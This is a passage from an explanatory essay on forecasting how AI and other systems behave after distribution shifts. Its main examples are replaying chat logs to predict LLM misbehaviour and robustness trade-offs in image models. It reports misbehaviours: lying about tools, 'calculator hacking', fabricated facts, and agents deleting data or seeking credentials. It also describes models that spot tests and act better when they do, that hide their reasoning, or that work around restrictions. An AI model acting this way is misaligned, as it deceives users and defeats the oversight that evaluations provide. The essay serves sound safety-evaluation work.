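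Malware is harder still, because its developers actively search for easier ways to avoid detection. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public detection tools and use the results to revise the code until nothing detects it. Spammers can do the same with a mail filter. Experts usually respond by periodically labelling new samples and retraining the detector, so new tricks can go undetected until the next update.

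Malware detection got worse over several years in two collections of Android apps. In *LAMDA* (2025), detection scores fell over time, while the false alarm rate stayed low and stable, probably because harmless apps changed less. The scores fell unevenly and were higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, so a trend line fitted to the early years would have been misleading. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also found a clear decline, and reports that combining several types of data worked better over long gaps than the best single type. Neither result shows how much of the change was a response to detectors, because malware also changes when phones and their software do.

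An incentive model can help by identifying what is hard for an attacker to change. An attacker can easily rename a file, but a program that steals passwords has to read them somehow. This reasoning covers only attacks that the developer can describe, so defending against unforeseen kinds of attack takes separate work.

### When nobody knows the response

The main objection to all this is that developers rarely know D(θ) before release. Perdomo and colleagues themselves expect it to be unknown in most cases. They also assume D(θ) stays fixed, so that releasing the same model twice has the same effect. This is doubtful if people learn from the first release.

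Records from an earlier program can help if they include its predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that having the predictions is necessary, but generally not sufficient, for learning how they affect outcomes. Suppose a school's program predicts a high risk of dropping out for every student with poor attendance, and teachers help those students. No one can separate the effect of poor attendance from the effect of the prediction using these records, because the two always occur together. Randomly varying some of the predictions would separate the effects, much as the random payments did in Kenya, but a school might reasonably refuse to assign help that way.

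A small trial may also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample act to make the predictions come true, while the wider population does the opposite. Replaying old conversations to a new chatbot gives even less information about feedback, because it doesn't show how users would react to the new answers.

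Asking people to guess the response costs little, and rough guesses can be useful. In a survey for the Kenyan study, 171 people predicted how much participants would change each behaviour. The costs of changing behaviour implied by their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) calculate in an online appendix that a rule for predicting income based on these guesses would have an error of $3.64 once the rule was disclosed, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. The guesses made no difference for a rule predicting intelligence.

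A developer can also put a range of responses into a robustness set. Suppose the shop's staff know only that each extra unit predicted raises sales by between 0.3 and 0.6 units. If the program predicts 10, as it would if it ignored feedback, it could be wrong by as much as 6. A prediction of about 18 would be wrong by at most 2.7. If the range included values above 1, the shop would also know not to let the program retrain itself without a limit.

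## Simulating deployment before release

A shift model can also be a procedure that produces examples of the inputs a system will receive. For instance, a developer may be able to assemble a realistic sample of the messages people will send to a chatbot next month, even though nobody could write a formula for all of them. The developer can then run the new system on the sample and count the failures. The result depends heavily on where the sample comes from, and the easiest source is the messages people sent to the previous version.

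### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach on the models behind ChatGPT. They call the model that is about to be released the candidate, and proceed as follows:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing information that identifies people.
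2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the candidate write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
5. Have another model grade every reply for each kind on the list. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
6. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

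Suppose a user asked the old model to look something up, the search tool failed, and the model reported the failure. The replay keeps the user's request and discards the old model's answer. If the candidate model invents a search result, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

The shift model behind this is simple:

P(conversation, reply) = P(conversation) × P(reply | conversation)

The first factor comes from the old logs and the second from the candidate. The method therefore assumes that people will keep having the same kinds of conversation and that only the replies will change. The no-change forecast instead assumes that misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the old model.

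Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

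The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The main results use the April forecasts, which the researchers registered after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### How good the forecasts were

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer wants to know which misbehaviours will become more common. OpenAI's older tests for this use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They cover nine of the content categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Across all 20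 categories, the replay predicted the right direction for 84% of changes of at least that size.

The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the replay was right in all five. If they were equally good, that would happen about 3% of the time. But three of the five concern extremist content, where the older test found no failures in any of the models and so could not show a change. The replay is probably better at predicting the direction of change, though the evidence comes from a few categories that appear repeatedly.

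Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
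| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in the first row almost exactly. Its worst forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

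OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would mean, for example, predicting 15 cases when the real number is 10. The published rates for GPT-5.4 show that reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would also have given a median error of about 1.5, because many misbehaviours were about as common in both models.

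Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the no-change forecast, but the results did not support it. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by an amount well within chance. Without the category for fabricated facts, the replay would have had the better average. The researchers had also copied the old rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

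They emphasise that the replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only three of the other nine. Looking only at the 11 categories favours the replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

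A more useful test is whether the replay is reliable when it predicts a large change. Based on the published rates, its forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in four of them and less accurate in the other four.

Part of the problem is that the simulation has a constant bias in some categories. For harassment, it gave 37.6 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, so the two models were about the same. The old model's actual figure was 56.0, so the simulated figures were too low, and comparing the new model's forecast with 56.0 would wrongly suggest a large fall. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. This is the better way to use the method, since a bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

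### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulation was unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. For each misbehaviour they then had three rates:

- A: GPT-5.4 replaying conversations from GPT-5.2 (the forecast)
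- B: GPT-5.4 replaying conversations from GPT-5.4
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

A and B differ only in the conversations, so the gap between them measures the change in user traffic. B and C involve the same model and the same kind of traffic, so the gap between them measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The total error is the product of the two:

C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

If the forecast is 10, the second simulation gives 20 and the real rate is 80, then changed traffic accounts for a factor of 2 and the unrealistic simulation for a factor of 4. The two errors can also partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

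If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so a factor of at least 8 must come from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from the live product's, a difference they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, because a developer can fix a simulation but can't control what users will ask. But the evidence comes from only one change of model, between two similar versions a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden increase in what models can do.

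Rates also varied a good deal while the same model was in use. In the median category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The reverse was true only in the categories with the most variation. Some of the movement during a deployment came from OpenAI updating the instructions it gives its models, not from changes in users. Even so, it is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available, rather than sample from a longer period as the researchers did.

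### How much old data still helps

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

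That is a modest loss for data two to three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also report that replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behaviour was new with that model. Old conversations can reveal new misbehaviour because the candidate model writes the replies, so the conversations only have to contain the kind of request that triggers the misbehaviour.

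WildChat worked much less well for categories involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but its size is unclear.

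The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of age. WildChat's volunteers may have differed from ordinary ChatGPT users from the start, for example by keeping private matters out of conversations they knew would be published.

### Simulating tools

Replay is harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. If the candidate runs a command that the old model never tried, the log contains no result for it. Given the real tools, the candidate could do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

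Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model shown a real session beside a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge mistook the simulated session for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

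Later results were a little lower, at 47.5% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 42% for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A newer model judged the last two, and it may have been better at spotting small mistakes.

A simulation can look right and still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, so checking how the model behaves in it is also useful. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI found misbehaviour rates within, or just about within, the margin of error of the real rates.

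The best evidence that replay can predict agents' behaviour comes from GPT-5.6. The simulation showed more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, than it had with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6, so the forecast did not rely purely on old data. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, because it had since changed the simulation too much. Frequent improvements are sensible, but they make it hard to establish how reliable the method is over time.

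OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor each attempt the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of its predecessor's. These counts are large enough to be fairly convincing evidence of a decrease, although flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

Models can often tell a conventional test from real use, and may behave better when they recognise a test. Replaying chats largely avoided this problem with GPT-5.2, but simulations may be becoming less effective at avoiding it with agents. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags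 than its predecessor. Leaving out these tasks helps only if models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its reasoning.

### What replay leaves out

A log contains only what people did with an earlier model under earlier conditions. It has no requests that use a tool released next month, and no questions about an election or an epidemic that has not yet happened. If people start using a more capable model for new purposes, such as running a small business, the log will contain few or no examples. The simulation also can't show how users will respond to the candidate's answers, because it stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

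Reweighting can't add kinds of conversation that are missing from the log, but a developer can write extra conversations about the new tool and include them in the replay. That part of the sample again depends on the developer's guesses, so it is best to report its results separately.

Seasonal changes are easier to handle if the logs go back at least a year. A developer releasing a model in September could supplement recent logs with conversations from the previous September, when students were also returning to school. The most recent logs are better for almost everything else.

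Simulations can also miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything less common than one in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in every ten million replies. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing an example, but a product that generates 100 million replies a day will produce about ten daily.

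Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs only in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in 1,000 of the total. If the failure rate in those conversations is one in 10,000, replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten examples. Dividing that rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in ten million. This saves a great deal of computing, but it works only if the developer already has a good idea of where the failures are.

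The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and it found nothing new in real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. This assumes that the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is that the search found one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they tested the search.

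### Generating road scenes

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because the most dangerous situations are rare in their recordings. They also replay logs, but a replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If the new software brakes earlier, the car behind it will not slow down in response, because that car only repeats its recorded movements. A useful simulator therefore has to model how other road users would react.

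Developers of self-driving cars can simulate deployment with a learned world model, which is one of several possible methods. They train a neural network on recorded drives to predict what the car's cameras and other sensors would pick up next, given what the car does. They can then use the model to generate scenes that are rare or absent in the recordings, such as a child running out from behind a lorry in heavy snow. Waymo, Wayve and Nvidia have built such models.

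A world model can generate situations that replayed conversations don't contain, but the developer decides how often they appear, whereas a replay keeps roughly their natural frequency. Suppose the driving software crashes in 20% of the generated scenes with the child. That means one crash every five million miles if such scenes occur once in a million miles, but one every 500 million if they occur once in 100 million. The simulator gives only the 20%, so the developer needs another source for the frequency, such as police records or insurance claims. Without one, the generated scenes are a robustness set and can't be used to forecast a crash rate.

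Developers can easily check a simulator's realism for common scenes by recreating a recorded drive, running the same software on both versions and comparing how it brakes and steers. This is more informative than judging whether the pictures look real, because a flaw too small for a person to notice can still change what the software does. Rare scenes have no recording to compare with, though developers can stage some of them on a test track with dummies.

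The weather model trained without strong cyclones wrongly predicted that a strong one would weaken, and a world model could make a similar mistake. If it were trained mostly on dry roads, it might show realistic ice but let the car stop as if the road were dry, so the driving software would pass a test it should fail.

The strongest check would be whether failures in simulation predict failures on the road. The number of simulated scenes alone is not evidence that they do. A developer could record the expected failure rate for each type of scene before a software update, then count real crashes, near misses and emergency stops afterwards, much as Williams and colleagues did for chatbots. The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming the failure rate under the previous software. The rarest scenes would produce too few real events to count, so the developer would have to rely on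 near misses or combine similar types of scene.

### Giving a system wider powers

The hardest case is a system that receives much wider powers than any earlier one had. Suppose a company has used an agent only to draft payments for a person to approve, and now wants to let it send them. The logs contain thousands of drafts but no payment that the agent sent by itself. A careful agent could have produced those drafts, but so could one that relies on someone else to catch its mistakes. As with the coin that was always at the end of the level, more drafts would not distinguish these two agents.

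Tests of wider powers also have to be harmless. The company can't let an untested agent move real money, so the test must differ from real use in the most important respect, which is whether the agent's actions have real consequences. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test could look for this difference. It would only need to recognise a few real opportunities to do harm.

Existing tests can miss failures caused by a new ability, as has already happened with long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the resulting failures, which the company discovered while a limited number of its staff were using the model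 under monitoring.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This was a sensible use of replay, but it was possible only after the failures had happened.

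One proposal for learning more in advance is to simulate the new powers, as OpenAI does with coding tools, so that the agent can attempt a harmful action without causing harm. Another is to build a few very realistic, expensive tests and compare their results with those of cheaper tests. If the agent behaves worse as the tests become more realistic, the cheaper tests are probably too optimistic. If it behaves the same, the result is reassuring only up to the level of realism tested. Measuring whether the agent can recognise the expensive tests would not remove this uncertainty, because an agent could hide this ability.

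The remaining proposal is to widen the agent's powers in small steps, using the logs from each step to help predict how it will behave at the next. The company might let its agent send payments of up to $10, then $100, then $1,000, and replay the latest requests before each increase. This keeps each shift small and limits the damage from a surprise. It works best when the risk grows gradually with the amount. An agent that handles $100 payments correctly will probably make few new kinds of honest mistake at $1,000. But an agent that would misuse its access only when there was enough money to be worth taking would look safe at every step below that amount.

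## Balancing expected and unexpected shifts

A shift model helps only with the changes it includes. A developer with limited time and money therefore has to decide how to divide them between preparing for those changes and making the system more robust in general. Preparing for expected shifts sometimes makes a system worse under unexpected ones. Experiments with image recognition have found such conflicts, but also measures that help with many shifts at once.

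### A choice between two systems

Suppose a developer can release one of two systems. The specialised system is wrong 5% of the time under anticipated shifts and 40% of the time under any others. The general system is wrong 10% and 20% of the time. If p is the probability that the next shift is an anticipated one, the expected errors in per cent are:

specialised: 5p + 40(1 − p)

general: 10p + 20(1 − p)

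Both equal 12% when p is 0.8, so the specialised system is better only if the shift model is right with probability above 80%. In general,

threshold = cH / (cH + G),

where G is what specialising gains under anticipated shifts (5 points), H is the harm it does under others (20 points), and c is how many times more costly an error is under an unanticipated shift. With c = 1 the threshold is 20/25, or 80%. With c = 10 it is 200/205, or about 98%. A high c is often realistic, because nobody is watching for these errors and they may continue for months before anyone corrects them.

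p is hard to estimate from a small number of past shifts. Suppose the developer looks up the last ten shifts at similar hospitals and finds that the shift model would have included nine. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 55% to nearly 100%, so the developer can't be confident that it exceeds even the 80% threshold. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need 14 shifts in a row that the model would have included. The 98% threshold would require about 120, and few developers have records of that many.

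The result also depends on how much harm specialising does. If the specialised system were wrong only 25% of the time under other shifts, the threshold would fall from 80% to 50%.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people at recognising pictures with that distortion, but the training rarely helped with other distortions and sometimes made the networks worse at them.

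The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did little better than chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight but scored 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

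In this experiment, preparing for more distortions was possible but gave almost no protection against a new one. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found a case where preparation did harm. They trained networks on small photographs with random noise added, then tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly:

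| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with varied changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise (like grain in dim light) | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Impulse noise (like salt and pepper) | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Noise disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect broad areas of light and dark. Yin and colleagues argue that training with noise made the network rely on broad patterns instead of fine detail, which left it more vulnerable to fog. In support, they found that when they added a disturbance that varied only gradually across each picture, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. But this explanation is incomplete, because when they trained a network on artificial noise with the same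 balance of fine and broad detail as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

The last column of the table shows results for AutoAugment, a mixture of image changes that earlier researchers chose to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. It beat ordinary training on all but one of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them. The harm in the middle column therefore came from preparing for only one kind of corruption.

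Yin and colleagues also trained models on all but one corruption and tested them on the one left out. This beat ordinary training in 12 of the 13 cases they could run. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, far above the 11% to 14% in the earlier experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that most corruptions in this set are similar to others in it, such as the several kinds of blur. But Geirhos and colleagues had also kept a second kind of noise in training, so differences in the pictures or the strength of the distortions must matter too.

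### Measuring resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether resemblance explains these results. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations, such as shifting a picture sideways or changing its colours. They then used a network's internal representation of pictures to measure the distance between each corruption and the most similar alteration in training. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance clearly correlated with lower error.

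A model's robustness to a change seems to depend only on the most similar alteration in its training data. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. This resembles the CoinRun result, where moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. A developer can therefore cover many different changes by including each one in a small share of the training data.

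The researchers then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that least resembled the standard set. They adjusted the strength so that a network with ordinary training found both sets about equally hard. The table shows error rates on a large collection of photographs, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Share of the improvement kept |
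|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Noise added to small patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment (distortions made by altered networks) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every augmentation method did worse on the dissimilar corruptions, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. But they all beat ordinary training on average, so preparing for the wrong corruptions mainly wasted effort. The narrow method lost nearly all of its advantage, while the broader ones kept more than half.

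### Unforeseen kinds of attack

Deliberate attacks show a clearer conflict. An attacker alters a picture to make a classifier fail, and may do so in a way the developer never considered. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against one common kind of attack at increasing strengths, then tested them on that kind and six others. A network scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as one trained specifically against that attack.

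| Strength of training | Score, expected attack | Average score, unforeseen attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Preparing for the expected attack also helped against unforeseen ones, up to a strength of about 4. Beyond that, the score on the expected attack kept rising for a while, but the score on unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only the expected attack would choose a strength of 16 and miss the drop on the others.

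Going from 4 to 16 gains 17.0 points against the expected attack and loses 4.8 against the others. By the threshold formula, the stronger training is therefore better on these scores alone if more than 22% of attacks are of the expected kind, a much lower threshold than 80%. But the stronger training also loses 9.4 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which would usually make it the worse choice if attacks are rare.

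Training against two kinds of attack together took twice the computing power and raised the best average score on unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. A related study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), found that training against attacks that warp a picture gave poor protection against other kinds and sometimes made those attacks more damaging.

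### Measures that help with many shifts

Corruptions and attacks are artificial, so in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected pictures with natural shifts. They compared four possible ways to improve robustness: larger networks, training on more labelled pictures, broad augmentation, and self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of a picture.

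All four measures helped with both artificial corruptions and real blurry photographs. Broad augmentation also helped with paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, reducing the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Larger networks helped there too, but the other two measures made little difference. In a set of clothing photographs, where the size, viewpoint and visibility of the clothes changed, none of the four helped much beyond improving accuracy in general.

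Shifts in geography were even harder to handle. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of North American shopfronts. The networks' error rate was 27.2% on similar photographs and 56.7% on photographs from France. The best augmentation method lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and three others raised it slightly. Blurring or distorting photographs of North American shopfronts does not reproduce the different architecture and design of French ones.

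*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) made a larger comparison of 19 methods on six datasets, using over 85,000 trained networks. Pretraining on other images and augmentation both often gave large gains, but no method was best in every case. For example, randomly changing colours was essential on a dataset of simple shapes but harmful on microscope images of tissue. Wiles and colleagues suggest that augmentation works when it imitates variation that really occurs, and can otherwise use up the network's capacity.

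Wiles and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot choose the best method from the dataset alone, and recommend focusing on cases where something is known about the shift. This is a good reason to model shifts even when the aim is general robustness, because the developer needs to know roughly what varies in order to choose a useful kind of breadth.

A later and still larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found less conflict between shifts. It tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data. Networks that improved under one shift tended to improve under others, even when the method was designed for only one, and simple augmentation did best overall. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. However, when one shift was much harder than the rest, it accounted for most of the difficulty,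 so testing that shift alone can give a reasonable idea of how hard the combination is.

This is strong evidence that conflict is not the general rule, but it comes from image classification, where the right label for a picture usually stays the same when the colour, background or camera changes. It is weaker evidence about hospital records or incomes, where the relation between input and outcome often changes.

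### What recent models show

The experiments on noise and fog are now partly out of date, because models trained on billions of pictures from the internet have already seen such corruptions and are no longer being tested on something new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that should be very rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, reversing the 2018 result. Unexpected distortions are evidently a smaller problem than they were, even for models not specifically prepared for them.

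Knowing the exact distortion still made a large difference. Li and colleagues took one large model and trained it further on pictures with all six distortions:

| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard lighting | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
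| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The extra training raised average accuracy on the six distortions from 57% to 88% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.6 points. The experiment was meant to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, so it did not measure how the training affected accuracy under other shifts.

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured how fine-tuning a model on one shift affects its robustness to others. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They fine-tuned models on one shifted set of pictures, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on several others. Before fine-tuning, a model first trained on two billion internet pictures was the most robust on most of the sets. It lost the most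 robustness during fine-tuning and ended up less robust than models first trained on far fewer pictures. The problem also appeared in models first trained on 400 million pictures, but not in those first trained on 100 million.

This is the closest modern equivalent of choosing between a specialised and a general system. A developer who trains a broad model for expected conditions may destroy much of the breadth that would have helped with unexpected ones. The finding applies to models that first learned by matching pictures to captions and were then fine-tuned on small datasets. Hwang and colleagues did not see the collapse in models that had learned from labelled pictures.

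Gentler methods reduce the loss. Adjusting only the last layer worked best for the model pre-trained on two billion images. Across the whole benchmark, the best method was averaging the parameters of the original model with those of several fine-tuned versions. In a model of the same size pre-trained on a much smaller set of labelled images, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the other sets by a mean of 1.3 points, and parameter averaging raised it by 3.9. Specialising can therefore improve performance under other shifts too, but developers have to test the model under those shifts before and after specialising to know whether it did.

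Current models also struggle with changes that are easy to anticipate. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of everyday image edits, such as compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust. Fine-tuning improved robustness to these edits without making the models less useful. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of change type and strength, and found that more parameters did not reliably make a model more robust. Developers therefore can't assume that a bigger model will handle expected shifts.

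### When conflict is unavoidable

A conflict is unavoidable when two possible futures require different answers to the same input. In the hospital example, a test order means a 31% chance of disease under the old policy and 14% under the new one. If the order is the program's only input, it has to give one number for both. Its worst-case error is smallest if it reports about 22.5%, which is off by 8 or 9 points in either future. A larger network or more records would not change this. The conflict disappears only if the program also has an input that distinguishes the two futures, such as the proxies that Reddy and colleagues recommend.

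A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when noise or fog is added, so one program could in principle handle both, as people do. Geirhos and colleagues' networks handled eight distortions at once, and AutoAugment improved accuracy on both noise and fog. The damage from training on noise was therefore avoidable and reflected the network's training data. Limited capacity can cause the same damage if a small network can learn only some of the useful patterns.

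Robustness to one kind of attack can conflict with robustness to another, even when neither attack changes the true label. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict must occur in a simple statistical setting. For example, a program might decide whether a patient is sick from one strong clue and many weak ones. One attacker can reverse the strong clue, and another can shift all the weak clues slightly. If the strong clue indicates "sick" and the weak ones indicate "healthy", the input could come from a healthy patient whose strong clue was reversed or a sick patient whose weak clues were shifted, and the program can't classify both correctly.

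Real conflicts can mix both kinds. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks that recognise handwritten digits to resist three kinds of attack at once, accuracy under attack was only 50%. This was partly because training had hidden some of the networks' weaknesses from the method that searched for them instead of removing them, a problem that better training could fix.

Developers can test whether a conflict between two conditions is avoidable or forced by training one system on data from both and comparing it with systems trained on each alone. If the performance gap shrinks with more data or a larger model, the conflict was avoidable. If it closes only when the system is told which condition it is in, the conflict was forced, and the developer should look for an input that identifies the condition. The test requires data from both conditions, so it can't show whether preparing for those conditions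 makes the system worse under a shift that nobody has described.

### Rules for dividing effort

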